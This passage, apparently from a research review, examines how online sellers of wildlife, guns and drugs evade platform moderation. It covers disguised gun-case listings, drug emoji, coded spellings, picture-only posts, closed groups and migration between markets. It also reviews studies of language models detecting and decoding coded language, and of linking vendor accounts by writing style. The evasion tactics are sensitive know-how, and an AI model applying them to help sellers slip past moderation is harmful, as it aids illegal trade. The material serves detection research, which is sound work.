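Xu and colleagues conclude that some sellers had moved from descriptive text to emoji and code words. Their counts are evidence that coded posts existed, but a reader can't tell whether the coded share was rising, because the published totals combine all the posts from December 2015 to April 2019.

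Many sellers trade openly. *Wildlife in Peril*, by ACCO, an alliance that campaigns against online crime, cites a 2020 study in which 58% of Facebook pages or groups trading wildlife had "sale", "sell" or "buy" in the title. A basic keyword list could have found those pages and groups.

### Guns listed as something else

The evidence on weapons comes mostly from small tests by journalists and campaign groups. One advantage over the wildlife evidence is that Facebook's ban on private gun sales has a known starting date, 29 January 2016. Some sellers continued openly after the ban. Nearly two years later, KBIA (2017), a public radio station in Missouri, found at least six Facebook groups with gun listings for that state alone, with about 2,600 members in total.

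In August 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that people were selling guns on Facebook Marketplace by advertising gun cases at the price of a gun. One case was listed at $950 when shops sold it for about $30, according to Business Insider. US senators then asked Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, how the company monitored such sales, in a letter reproduced by Vote Smart.

Less than five months later, The Trace's *Facebook Marketplace Users Continue to Thwart Site Ban on Gun Sales* (2020) described the same disguise, but the listings now had unusually low prices. Reporters wrote to 34 sellers of gun cases or packaging in nine states, and 20 immediately offered firearms. In South Carolina, a seller used a $10 rifle case to advertise more than $2,000 worth of guns and accessories.

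By August 2020, some sellers were advertising stickers alongside gun makers' logos, according to GigaLaw's *Gun Sellers Find New Tactic to Avoid Facebook's Limits on Selling Guns*. In 2022, Silva and Carter found dozens of listings for supposedly empty gun cases, as they reported in *We searched for listings of gun parts on Facebook*. Some of the listings had prices close to that of a gun, while others had placeholder prices.

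Sellers seem to have accumulated disguises over time. High prices were back by 2022, and *Stopping the Fraudulent Sale of Firearms Act*, a US bill summary from Senator Padilla's office that cites deaths from 2023, still describes the sticker disguise as routine. The record doesn't establish that each disguise replaced one Facebook had learned to detect, and nobody outside the company knows whether its software looked for high prices in 2019. The dates show only when a journalist noticed each disguise, and sellers may have begun using it long before.

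The samples are also small. Twenty of The Trace's 34 sellers (59%) immediately offered a gun, but even if the sellers had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 74%. Silva and Carter also describe a test by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote to ten sellers and received photographs of guns from five. Olson had picked listings that hinted at something else, so her result can't show how often an ordinary gun-case listing is a disguise. The other 14 sellers in The Trace's sample may include people who really were selling cases, and a detector would have to distinguish them from gun sellers using nearly identical text.

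Paid advertisements use both plain and coded language. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* describes gun advertisements on Meta's platforms. Many named or showed specific firearms, while others used slang or emoji, including one from July 2024 that combined a slang term for guns with three green water pistols. That emoji is a doubtful example of coding because Apple replaced its black pistol with the water pistol in 2016, so someone looking for a gun emoji may have no more literal choice.

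### Drug emoji

DEA's *Emoji Drug Code* is a guide for parents, teachers and others who look after young people. It lists emoji for counterfeit prescription pills, such as fake oxycodone and Xanax, and for other drugs, including cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine. It also lists what it calls dealer signals, which identify an account that sells drugs or indicate a large batch or high potency. Sellers can therefore use emoji to replace much of a sales pitch as well as the name of the drug.

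The guide's purpose limits its use for building a detector. The DEA describes the emoji as common examples from its investigations and notes that the list is incomplete. It gives no figures for how often dealers use each symbol or how often other people use it innocently. The rate of innocent use matters more for precision, because a detector that flagged a widely used emoji on its own would flag mostly innocent posts. Combinations are more useful, such as a drug symbol with a potency symbol and an invitation to make contact.

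The guide is also weak evidence of change because it gives no earlier figures for comparison. Users and dealers had dozens of names for heroin and cannabis before social media existed, so those names can't have begun as a response to moderation software. People may have carried the same habit over to emoji, with evasion as only one of their reasons.

### From words to pictures

A seller can also leave the product out of the text and show it only in the photograph. The Straits Times' *For sale on Facebook* (2026) describes a post by a Thai account that advertised "seasonal wild delicacies". The photograph showed a pale animal curled up on a weighing scale, which only a close look revealed to be a pangolin without its scales. The wording could apply to many lawful foods. An image model trained on living pangolins or loose scales might also miss it, because the scales are a pangolin's most recognisable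 feature.

Sellers can also put text in the picture, as with the prices Bellingcat asked Meta about. Even when software extracts that text, the detector has to decode any coded terms.

Ainuddin Wahid Abdul Wahab, a computer scientist at Universiti Malaya, said in The Sun Daily's *Wildlife traffickers exploiting social media, e-commerce sites* (2025) that traffickers in Malaysia now rely more on images than on text to evade automated filters. This is an expert's judgement, and the article gives no counts to support it.

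Judging by the available counts, pictures seem to accompany text more often than they replace it. Only one of the 639 sales posts in Xu and colleagues' study had only images, and many of the ivory posts that Mou and colleagues collected had no picture. But both studies would tend to undercount picture-only posts. Xu and colleagues began with a keyword search, which can't find posts without words, so they could reach such posts only through accounts that had also used a keyword. A reliable estimate would need a random sample of posts, which usually only the platforms can draw.

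### Does detection cause the change?

Coded listings on a moderated site don't prove that moderation caused the coding. The clearest test comes from health content. In 2012, Instagram blocked searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Like a lexicon, the policy acted on particular words. It also created a natural experiment, an event that affected one group of people and not another without researchers arranging it.

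*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined about 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 and identified 672 altered spellings of 17 hashtags that Instagram had restricted. Over time the altered spellings became more common and differed more from the originals.

That pattern could have reflected a general fashion for odd spelling, so a follow-up study, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues' *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), compared Instagram with Twitter, which had not restricted the tags. On Instagram, the share of posts with an altered tag rose by 13.1 percentage points after the restrictions. On Twitter, it changed by 3.4 points, a difference small enough to be chance. Even if the whole Twitter change was a general trend towards altered spelling, the restrictions would still account for

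13.1 − 3.4 = 9.7 percentage points.

The Twitter variants were also milder. Of 608 tweets with an altered tag, only 23 had one at an edit distance greater than 1.

The comparison has weaknesses. The Twitter sample contained 4,043 tweets and began only three months before the restrictions, and the two sites had somewhat different users. The Instagram posts were also collected in late 2014, and if posts with plain tags had disappeared by then, the share with altered tags would have risen even if nobody had changed their spelling. In studies of trafficking, a high proportion of coded listings may likewise mean that sellers have adapted, or that the platform has already removed the plain ones.

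Stewart and colleagues also looked at who used the altered tags. With other timing variables held constant, their model implies that the odds of a post containing one rose by about 32% a year across the community but fell by about 21% for each year a member had been posting. New arrivals drove the change, and they tended to go back to standard spelling as they stayed. This pattern is odd if evasion is the only motive, since long-standing members had as much reason to avoid the restrictions as newcomers did. Posts with more heavily altered tags also received slightly more likes.

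The researchers suggest that newcomers may use extreme spellings to show that they belong or to claim a tag as their own, and that some may be banned users with new accounts who are trying not to be banned again. Only the last motive is a direct response to enforcement. The restrictions may have started the practice, and group identity may have helped it spread. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes users who later went further and avoided hashtags and other textual clues altogether.

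These findings may not apply to trafficking. People who posted about eating disorders had nothing to sell and risked a ban rather than a prison sentence. Traffickers have stronger reasons to hide, but they also need strangers to understand the offer, which limits how far they can disguise it.

Within trafficking, the best evidence comes from cases where a platform's rules and the law differ. US federal law allows many private gun sales, so fear of the police doesn't explain the gun-case listings well. One Tennessee seller who spoke to The Trace advertised a gun case on Facebook but had also listed the guns themselves on two sites that allow firearm sales, so the disguise was for Facebook.

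Selling a rhinoceros hornbill can bring up to five years in prison in Indonesia, but a seller who knew the law still advertised one in the open West Bogor group. When another member warned the seller to be careful not to get caught, the seller answered, "That's the risk." By contrast, the organisers of another group asked for codes because they feared losing the group. These are only two cases, but they suggest that some sellers worry more about moderation than about arrest.

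Some apparent code words are only trade jargon. Members of all nine Indonesian groups used an abbreviation for wild-caught animals that is common among animal traders. Mongabay presents it as a form of concealment, but sellers who use it are telling buyers that the animal came from the wild, which could incriminate them. Such words are useful for detection because sellers may keep using them even after they appear in a lexicon.

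## What buyers and language models can still understand

Disguising a listing hides it from some buyers as well as from the detector. Drug-market researchers call this the transparency paradox. *#Sponseredathlete*, a study of performance-enhancing drugs marketed on Facebook and Instagram, explains that illicit sellers need customers to see them but can't be too explicit about what they offer. How heavily sellers can disguise a public listing depends on whether buyers stop understanding it before detectors stop recognizing it. Researchers have begun to measure this, but mostly on content other than trafficking.

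### A model of disguise

Algospeak is wording that people alter so that moderation software will miss it but other people will still understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the trade-off between these two aims. The model draws on research into conversation. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) described how two people settle on a way to refer to something. The speaker offers a phrase, the listener accepts it or the two revise it, and both try to keep their joint effort low. Someone scrolling past a public listing has no such history with the seller and may not bother to ask what it means, so each further alteration should lose some readers.

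Fillies and colleagues describe the loss with a logistic curve:

*U*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + exp(α(*d* − β)))

Here *d* is the amount of disguise, such as the number of altered words, and *U* is the share of readers who recover the meaning. The midpoint, β, is the amount of disguise at which half the readers understand the message. When *d* equals β, the exponent is zero, exp(0) is 1, and *U* is one half. The value α sets how steeply comprehension falls. With α = 1.5 and β = 3, about 95% of readers understand a message with one altered word, 50% with three, and 5% with five. The detector has a similar curve, *D*(*d*), with its own midpoint.

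A message succeeds only if the detector misses it and the reader understands it, so the model scores each level of disguise by the product *U*(1 − *D*). If the two curves are equally steep, the product is highest halfway between their midpoints. With α at 1.5 and the detection midpoint at three altered words, the highest score is about 3% if the comprehension midpoint is one altered word and about 67% if it is five. Disguise is therefore useful mainly when readers can understand more heavily altered messages than the detector can catch.

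A threshold of one half suits someone who wants a mass audience, but a seller with one parrot needs one buyer. For any other share of readers τ, the same curve gives

*d* = β + ln((1 − τ)/τ) / α.

In the first example, a message that only 5% of readers need to understand can have five altered words instead of three. Sellers are probably less limited by their need for buyers than people who spread misinformation are by their need for a wide audience.

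### Testing the model on COVID-19 misinformation

Fillies and colleagues tested these ideas on false statements about COVID-19. They wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words that GPT-4o correctly labelled as misinformation. GPT-4o then picked out the six words in each sentence that contributed most to the label. A researcher altered these words step by step, starting with the most influential, until about half the sentence had changed. In one item, emoji replace "brain" and "die", then "oxygen", "mask" and "wear". The researchers applied seven strategies, including altered spelling, abbreviation, paraphrase and code words, at five levels each, which produced 700 items (20 × 7 × 5).

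Seven language models then did two tasks. In the detection task, each model decided whether a statement contained misinformation. In the comprehension task, it tried to reconstruct the original words, and an answer counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to them. As disguise increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and comprehension fell significantly in 33.

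The choice of strategy affected detection more than the choice of model. Simple character substitutions had little effect, and GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of statements after five substitutions. Code words had a much larger effect, as the midpoints show.

| Model | Comprehension midpoint (code words) | Detection midpoint (code words) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.2 | 1.7 |
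| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8 | 2.7 or 3.7 |

A midpoint below 1 means most reconstructions failed as soon as one code word appeared. The paper gives two detection midpoints for GPT-4o-mini, and the lower one fits better with its report that 80% of statements with four code words escaped detection.

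Every model lost the ability to interpret code words before it lost the ability to detect the statements containing them. The models could often flag a statement without interpreting its code word, because the rest of the sentence provided enough context. A detector might likewise recognise an offer from its price, contact details and phrasing, even if it cannot interpret the name used for the good.

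But the order was different for two of the other strategies. GPT-4o and Grok stopped flagging most statements after roughly three to five changes, although they could still reconstruct most of the altered words at every level tested. A detector built on those models would have missed messages that the same models could decode. Asking a model to decode a text before judging it might therefore recover some of the missed detections, though Fillies and colleagues did not test that.

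The largest gap in the study is that it used language models in place of human readers. The comprehension task was also stricter than anything a buyer faces. A buyer who can't name the exact missing word may still get the gist, with help from the photograph and the group's name. But someone glancing at a post may understand less than a model that has been told to decode it. All the sentences were in English, and a researcher wrote the disguises, which may differ from those people use in practice. Nobody has shown that the same midpoints, or even the same order, hold for trafficking.

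### What people can read

Two Chinese collections provide some evidence about human readers, though again from other kinds of content. For *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025), native speakers rated the readability of toxic sentences in which software had altered about 28% of the text. The average rating was 3.94 out of 5, but the researchers discarded sentences that scored below 3, so the average can't show where comprehension fails.

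Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Google Maps reviews in which Chinese-speaking customers disguise some of their wording, often to hide a complaint from the business. The researchers read 5,391 restaurant reviews and found coded language in only 19 (0.35%). A wider search brought the total to 900 reviews with 184 different coded forms, 111 of which appeared only once.

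Wan and colleagues argue that there is a trade-off between how easily a code spreads and how well it hides its meaning. People pass on codes that are funny or easy to recognise, but these hide less. Obscure codes hide more but take effort and shared background to understand, and even the two annotators found some hard to interpret. The counts alone are weak support for this argument. The most common form, which appears 102 times, is a playful way of writing a grammatical particle and conceals nothing. The search also started from a dictionary of known forms, so it probably missed many one-off codes.

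The argument plausibly still applies to sellers. If they use a code to attract strangers, strangers must be able to learn it, and investigators can learn it the same way.

### Slang that a model has never seen

A new code word is the hardest case for a lexicon, but a language model may be able to infer its meaning from the surrounding text. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wanted to monitor the overdose crisis, so they looked for any tweets that referred to opioids, not only offers to sell them.

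The first test used existing slang. "Smack" can mean heroin or a slap, and of 5,895 tweets from September 2022 that contained the word, only 28 (0.5%) concerned opioids. A lexicon that included it would have a precision of 0.005 on those tweets. GPT-5 had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.89. Gemini did worst, largely because it flagged more unrelated or ambiguous tweets.

In another test, where the models had no particular word to examine, their recall ranged from 0.69 to 0.97, while none of six published lexicons exceeded 0.39. Four of the lexicons, however, were more precise than any of the models. The recall figures are probably too high, especially for GPT-4, because the researchers labelled every tweet that GPT-4 had flagged but only a small random sample of the rest.

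To imitate new slang, Carpenter and colleagues took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 others that used the same eight ambiguous terms innocently, and replaced each term with the name of a Pokémon. Before the change, all four models classified at least 90% of the tweets correctly. Afterwards, on average, they found 59% of the opioid tweets, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. A lexicon based on DEA slang terms flagged nearly all the opioid tweets before the change and 10% of them afterwards.

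On average, a model found about 47 of the 80 opioid tweets, missed 33 and wrongly flagged about one other tweet. If the opioid tweets had been disguised listings, the evasion rate would have been 41%. A flag from such a detector would be a good lead, but the absence of a flag wouldn't be evidence that a page was clean.

The precision would not carry over to a live platform, because half the test tweets were about opioids. The averages imply about 0.9 false flags among the 80 innocent tweets, a rate of about 1.1%. If only 0.5% of tweets with a new word concerned opioids, as with "smack", the formula for precision gives

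0.005 × 0.59 / (0.005 × 0.59 + 0.995 × 0.011) ≈ 0.21.

That estimate could be far too low, because a test with 80 innocent tweets can't measure a small error rate. In the much larger "smack" collection, GPT-5 wrongly flagged only five of 5,867 tweets, and the human annotator had been unsure about all five. At that rate, precision would be about 0.78. The invented-slang test can't show where in this range a working detector would fall.

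The recall of 0.59 may be less of a problem than it appears. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a model that catches a few posts with a new term can alert an analyst, who can then search for the term directly. This works best when sellers use the same word in many different sentences. If they repeatedly copy one listing, a model that misses the first copy will probably miss the rest.

The test was also easier than interpreting some real disguised listings, because it changed only the slang in each tweet. A seller could make the whole listing vaguer, which would give both models and strangers less information to work from.

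Carpenter and colleagues support monitoring whole populations but strongly oppose using language models to censor, profile or criminalise individuals. They note that posts may be entirely false. Even a correct flag shows only that a post refers to opioids, so investigators would need other evidence that its author was selling them.

### Teaching a model how codes work

A developer can tell a model how people usually make coded words, rather than wait for each new one to appear. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) sorted coded expressions by how a reader recovers their meaning. Their taxonomy has 11 main classes, such as substitution by sound, shortening to initials and new meanings for ordinary words, with 33 subclasses. They added the taxonomy's descriptions to the instructions for three language models and asked the models which posts contained coded language.

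The test used 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts, all in English. Two annotators labelled each post before assigning any class, and found coded language in 44.8%. This share is much higher than in a random sample because the researchers deliberately included posts with likely terms. Recall and precision in the table refer to coded posts, not illegal listings.

| Model | Recall without taxonomy | Recall with taxonomy | Precision without taxonomy | Precision with taxonomy |
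|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

With Firoozfar and colleagues' taxonomy, overall accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 1.0 for Claude and 3.0 for DeepSeek. Their taxonomy beat the best of four earlier ones by 3.8, 0.9 and 2.1 points, respectively. They did not compare it with a word list, so the study doesn't show how much a taxonomy adds to or improves on one.

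How much a taxonomy covers seems to matter more than whether the model has one. GPT-5.4 was less accurate with two of the earlier taxonomies, which covered fewer kinds of code, than with no taxonomy. A model may treat a partial list of mechanisms as a complete definition and miss anything outside it. The new taxonomy's benefit also varied by platform. It raised GPT-5.4's macro F1 above the best alternative by 12.1 points on Bluesky but only 0.8 on TikTok.

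The gains differed by mechanism, which fits the trade-off between disguise and comprehension. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.59 to 0.95 for codes that follow a fixed, reversible rule. A reader or model that knows the rule can decode a message without having seen it before. Recall rose from 0.56 to 0.71 for ordinary words that had taken on a new meaning by convention, the lowest recall of any class when the model used the taxonomy. Nothing in such a word indicates its new meaning, so a reader has to learn it from other people or infer it from context. These comparisons somewhat favour the new taxonomy because it also defined the classes.

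New codes can also combine old mechanisms. Of the 1,737 coded expressions in the collection, 257 (14.8%) used more than one. The taxonomy also helped with Chinese, although nobody had adapted it to that language. On 800 of the Chinese reviews that Wan and colleagues had collected, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 0.58 to 0.70 and Claude's from 0.72 to 0.81.

On a platform where coded posts are rare, the extra recall would come with many more false flags. If 1% of 10,000 posts contained coded language, then at the error rates in this test GPT-5.4 would find about 60 of the 100 coded posts without the taxonomy and 77 with it. Its false flags would rise from about 670 to 990. Reviewers would check more than 300 additional posts with no coded language to find 17 more coded ones. Many of those 17 would have nothing to do with illegal trade, because people also use coded language to discuss sex,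 politics or their own health without losing visibility. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend their method for early screening, with separate models or people to judge intent and harm, and reject it as a basis for automatic enforcement. They have not tested it on listings, pictures or video.

### Closed groups

All of this assumes the seller is writing for strangers. Members of a closed group may have learned its vocabulary from earlier conversations, which moves the comprehension midpoint to a higher level of disguise. If the detector lacks that background, its own midpoint does not change. In the earlier numerical example, moving the comprehension midpoint from one altered word to five raised the best score from 3% to 67%.

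People who overhear a conversation can understand it much less well than those taking part. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1989 study by Schober and Clark in which one person described pictures so that a partner could match them. Partners, who could ask questions, matched the pictures almost perfectly. Overhearers who listened from the start were right about 80% of the time in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Those who began listening in the third round were right only 68% to 73% of the time, even when they could pause the recording.

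Wang and colleagues gave a similar task to seven models that process text and images, using transcripts of ten pairs of students identifying ten pictures of dogs or baskets over four rounds. The students always succeeded, and by the second round they needed about half as many words. The larger commercial models identified between 46% and 77% of the pictures, depending on the round and where they started. They did not improve consistently as they read more, and giving two of the models the correct answers after each round made no significant difference.

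These pairs were trying to be clear, and they had agreed on names for pictures, not prices or contraband. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind those of late 2026, which may do much better. The human results are therefore less likely to go out of date. A detector that receives a single reported message from a closed group is in a worse position than the late listeners, because it has none of the earlier conversation and can't ask what a word means. Access to the group's older messages should help, since people tend to describe things more fully before they settle on a short name.

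Closed groups also differ in how closed they are. A group of five regular customers can use words that nobody else knows, but a group with thousands of members has to teach its codes to newcomers. Reporters worked out the price codes of the large Jakarta animal groups, for example. An investigator who can join such a group, or read its rules, can learn its codes much as a new buyer does.

Sellers who disguise their offers more heavily reach fewer people. *Sellers' risk perceptions in public and private social media drug markets* (2019) draws on 107 interviews with drug sellers and buyers in the Nordic countries. Public groups let sellers find more customers but carried a high risk, while private contact required more knowledge and felt safer. The boundary between public and private selling is less clear on messaging apps. For *Dealing with Apps* (2026), Wanke, Hewelt and colleagues interviewed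 19 people in Poland who had bought drugs through social media or messaging apps, mainly Telegram. They describe markets that combine easily searchable offers with private channels, referrals and vetting.

A closed group that wants new customers still has to reach people who don't know its vocabulary. It can rely on personal referrals, which leave little text for a detector to analyze, or advertise publicly. A public advertisement has to be clear enough for strangers to understand, so it may be easier to detect than members' messages to one another.

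## Moving to other platforms, accounts and private chats

A seller can also move a listing, without changing its wording, to a place the detector doesn't scan. Trade that moves to another place or form after enforcement, instead of stopping, is called displacement. A platform's own figures may not show it. If half of its illegal sellers leave for another site, the platform finds fewer illegal listings, but buyers may get as many animals or drugs as before.

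Sellers have four main ways to move. The entries in the table are mostly inferences, though studies of drug markets support those about reputation.

| Move | What the seller keeps | What the seller loses |
|---|---|---|
| New account on the same platform | The platform's audience and groups | Ratings, followers and posting history |
| New platform | Customers who follow, if they recognise the name | Ratings on the old site and customers who stay there |
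| Private channel | Existing customers | Strangers who would have found a public listing |
| Several platforms at once | A working shop when one site closes | Time, and some secrecy, because the accounts may resemble each other |

*How Cybersecurity Behaviors affect the Success of Darknet Drug Vendors* (Balakrishnan and Grinberg, 2025) reports that customer ratings replace personal trust on dark-web drug markets, and that sellers with high ratings can charge more. A vendor who starts again under a new name loses that advantage. Many vendors have little reputation to lose, however. The paper cites research in which almost 45% of sellers on Silk Road, an early drug market, were active for less than 30 days.

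Wildlife sellers on Facebook build their reputations informally. *Wildlife has a Facebook problem* (Gray and Haysom, 2026) describes traders who post screenshots of bank transfers and past sales to show that they are genuine. A ban removes these posts, but a seller can probably replace them faster than a drug market seller can rebuild years of ratings.

### From Chinese shopping sites to WeChat

The best-known case of displacement in the online wildlife trade comes from China. NRDC's *Social Media Slaughter* reports that in May 2012 TRAFFIC, an organisation that monitors the wildlife trade, searched 15 websites for five products, including ivory and rhino horn, and found about 50,000 illegal advertisements. The next month, 15 e-commerce companies signed a zero-tolerance declaration. New advertisements then fell to about a quarter of their earlier number and stayed there.

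TRAFFIC later began tracking social platforms such as WeChat. In one month it found 77 rhino horn products, 46 casques of the helmeted hornbill and thousands of ivory products, all from six dealers. Dealers could make their accounts private, and they regularly checked their followers and blocked people who never bought anything. This kept investigators out but also excluded some potential customers. Crawford Allan, a wildlife trafficking expert at WWF and TRAFFIC, said that when a platform closed one account, the same person opened another with a different profile.

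These observations fit displacement but don't prove it. NRDC gives no WeChat count from before the 2012 agreement, and some dealers may have joined WeChat because their customers were there. The fall on shopping sites is also uncertain. TRAFFIC had searched for 12 code words, so a seller who stayed and switched to a different code word would have looked like one who had left. TRAFFIC later searched 25 sites for 64 code words, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

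The cause of the earlier growth in online wildlife trade is also unclear. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime cites anecdotal evidence that enforcement against physical markets, particularly in Asia, may have pushed traders online in the 2000s and 2010s. But the internet also gave them wider reach and free marketing, so some would have moved anyway.

### Why so much wildlife trade stays on Facebook

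If sellers readily moved away from scrutiny, their listings should be scattered. The Global Monitoring System, which the Global Initiative runs with conservation groups, found the opposite. Between 14 April 2024 and 1 March 2026, its analysts in ten countries recorded 21,904 advertisements for 266,535 wildlife products on 61 platforms. Facebook had 16,290 of the advertisements, or 74%. WhatsApp came next with about 5%. (The roughly 22,000 animals and parts in Eco-Business's account of the monitoring are in fact these advertisements.)

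The way analysts found the advertisements probably inflates Facebook's share. They came across 12,782 of the Facebook advertisements without searching, either in groups or through Facebook's recommendations. That leaves 3,508 that they found by searching. The other 60 platforms had 5,614 advertisements between them. Even if analysts found every one of those by searching, Facebook's share of the search results would be

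3,508 / (3,508 + 5,614) ≈ 38%.

Facebook would still be far ahead of any other platform. The difference between 38% and 74% also suggests why sellers value it, since a buyer who joins one animal group soon sees others. About three-quarters of the Facebook advertisements were in groups, and sellers typically posted the same advertisement in many similar groups. This lets them keep selling on Facebook if any one group is closed.

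In the Philippine study of 156 species, however, Soriano-Redondo and Alwasiti found trade mainly on web pages indexed by Google and on Twitter. The result may depend on what data researchers can collect. Gray and Haysom report that Facebook restricted automated access for outsiders after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, so most independent monitoring of its groups had to be done manually.

Sellers on Facebook seem to be under little pressure to leave. Gray and Haysom describe a 2022 investigation in which researchers from the campaign group Avaaz used Facebook's search bar and, within 48 hours, found 129 posts offering endangered species. Facebook appeared to remove 13% of the posts before they were reported. A week after the researchers reported the rest, only 43% were gone. Gray told Eco-Business that other e-commerce platforms "seem to be more willing" to moderate. Even sellers who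 fear a ban may disguise their posts rather than leave, as members of the Jakarta animal groups did with their price codes.

Few wildlife sellers appear to have moved to the dark web. Studies of its markets have found little wildlife for sale, and the Global Initiative takes the ease of finding illegal advertisements on ordinary sites as a sign that sellers run little risk there. A parrot seller who moved to the dark web would lose nearly every casual buyer. The evidence suggests that wildlife sellers move when a platform makes staying difficult, as the Chinese shopping sites may have done, and otherwise stay where the buyers are. It is not enough to predict where Facebook's sellers would go if Facebook enforced its rules more strictly.

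Private chat is a partial exception, because sellers use it whether or not they are under pressure. Gray and Haysom cite a 1999 article about Singapore, where traders were already advertising animals online under false names and giving pager numbers. In the Global Monitoring System's data, deals that began on public posts usually continued in private messages and ended with a bank transfer or an escrow payment, in which a third party holds the money. A request to continue in private is therefore weak evidence that a seller is avoiding a detector.

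Private chats limit what a detector can find. The Conversation's *Big tech, regulators and conservationists must unite to tackle online wildlife trade* notes that traders can use private messages to discuss what else is available, so the public listing may show only part of the stock.

### Drug vendors after a market closes

Migration is easier to track between dark-web drug markets, because they close on known dates and vendors often take a username or encryption key with them to the next market. In July 2017, police closed two markets, AlphaBay and Hansa, in Operation Bayonet. The FBI took AlphaBay offline early in the month without announcing its role, and many users moved to Hansa, which Dutch police were secretly running. The Dutch police ran Hansa for 27 days before shutting it on 20 July. In that time they monitored about 1,000 transactions a day and gathered 10,000 postal addresses,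 according to IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018).

A third market, Dream Market, took in many of the displaced users. Using daily copies of its forum, van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) found in *Lost in the Dream?* that new forum registrations rose from about 20 a day to more than 60. They then used Grams, a search engine that connected vendor accounts with the same username or PGP key, to trace the 220 vendors who registered in July and August. A PGP key is a public code that customers use to encrypt messages to a vendor, and it also helps them recognise the vendor elsewhere.

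Grams linked 131 of the 220 vendors to AlphaBay, Hansa or both, mostly to AlphaBay. The other 89 had no visible history. Among the 131, about 66% had kept both their username and their key, while 20% had changed only the key, 8% only the username and 6% both.

It would be easy to conclude that two-thirds of displaced vendors take no precautions, but vendors who hid successfully would be among the 89. If all of those were old vendors with new identities, the share who took no precautions would be only

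(0.66 × 131) / 220 ≈ 39%.

The true share lies somewhere between 39% and 66%, unless Grams linked some accounts wrongly.

The timing suggests the type of police action mattered. AlphaBay vendors began arriving under recognisable identities soon after their market disappeared. After police revealed they had been running Hansa, the number of vendors with no history grew, while arrivals from Hansa stopped. Van Wegberg and Verburgh infer that many sellers abandoned their reputations because they feared police had identified them. That is plausible, but some of the 89 may have been beginners, and Hansa had been a small market before AlphaBay closed. Grams shut down in December 2017, so nobody can repeat the analysis with the same tool.

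The 220 vendors were also a small fraction of those affected, since the FBI estimated that AlphaBay had 40,000 vendors. The rest may have moved elsewhere, stopped selling, or joined Dream Market without registering on its forum. Earlier closures seem to have achieved less. Van Wegberg and Verburgh cite research showing that total sales across dark-web markets grew after police closed Silk Road and its successor.

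Vendors also move when police are not directly involved. The administrators of Flugsvamp 3.0, a Swedish drug market, closed it on 30 October 2021, citing unspecified security reasons. A successor opened three days later, but there were rumours of fraud about it. *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors* (Waldner and Moeller, 2024) studied 83 Swedish vendors who moved to Archetyp, a market run from Germany.

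Vendors with more sales per day tended to move earlier, and forum discussions suggested that others followed them. Waldner and Moeller attribute this to the revenue lost each day by waiting, which is higher for busy vendors, while less popular ones can wait to see where customers go. If the pattern holds elsewhere, investigators could watch a few large vendors to learn where a market will re-form. European police closed Archetyp itself in June 2025, so any of these vendors still trading there had to move again.

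Some drug sellers may have left dark-web markets altogether. Waldner and Moeller note that these markets may be losing importance to other forms of online drug selling. Wanke and colleagues interviewed Polish buyers who used Telegram, which has searchable offers and private channels. A seller there can move a customer from a public offer to a private chat within the same app, which probably loses fewer customers than asking them to install another. But interviews with 19 buyers can't show how many Telegram sellers came from markets that had closed.

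### Gun sellers after Facebook's ban

The evidence on weapons comes from individual cases. The Tennessee seller who advertised a gun case on Facebook could already list the guns openly on two other sites, so presumably stayed on Facebook for its audience. Such cases show that sellers can disguise listings and use several sites at once, but not how many sellers left Facebook after its 2016 ban.

### Linking accounts by writing style and sales records

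When a banned seller returns, a platform or investigator needs to connect the new account to the old one. Shared phone numbers and photographs are the simplest links. Where sellers have changed those, researchers have tried to match accounts by writing style.

In *VendorLink*, Saxena, Van Dijck and colleagues (2023) trained the language model BERT to identify a vendor from an advertisement's title and description. Vendors differ in their use of capitals, punctuation and abbreviations, and the model did slightly better when its input kept capital letters. It reached a macro F1 of 0.90 on 272,696 advertisements from almost 3,900 vendors on three dark-web markets. It needed at least 20 advertisements per vendor to work well, so the researchers put all vendors with fewer into a single class called "others".

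This test measured whether the model could recognise more advertisements from a vendor it already knew. The model did worse on two smaller markets that were not in its training data, where its micro F1, which gives every advertisement equal weight, was 0.74. Even that score may overstate its performance, because the correct label for any unfamiliar vendor was "others", which does not identify the vendor. The macro F1 was only 0.24, although Saxena and colleagues consider that figure unreliable because many known vendors were absent from the new markets. When they trained a smaller model on advertisements from those markets, building on what BERT had learned, macro F1 rose to 0.81.

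To find accounts that might belong to the same unknown person, they compared the advertisements directly. BERT turns each advertisement into a row of numbers, and the software measures how similar two rows are. A vendor who sells many kinds of goods has advertisements that differ from each other, so the researchers adjusted for how much each vendor's own advertisements vary:

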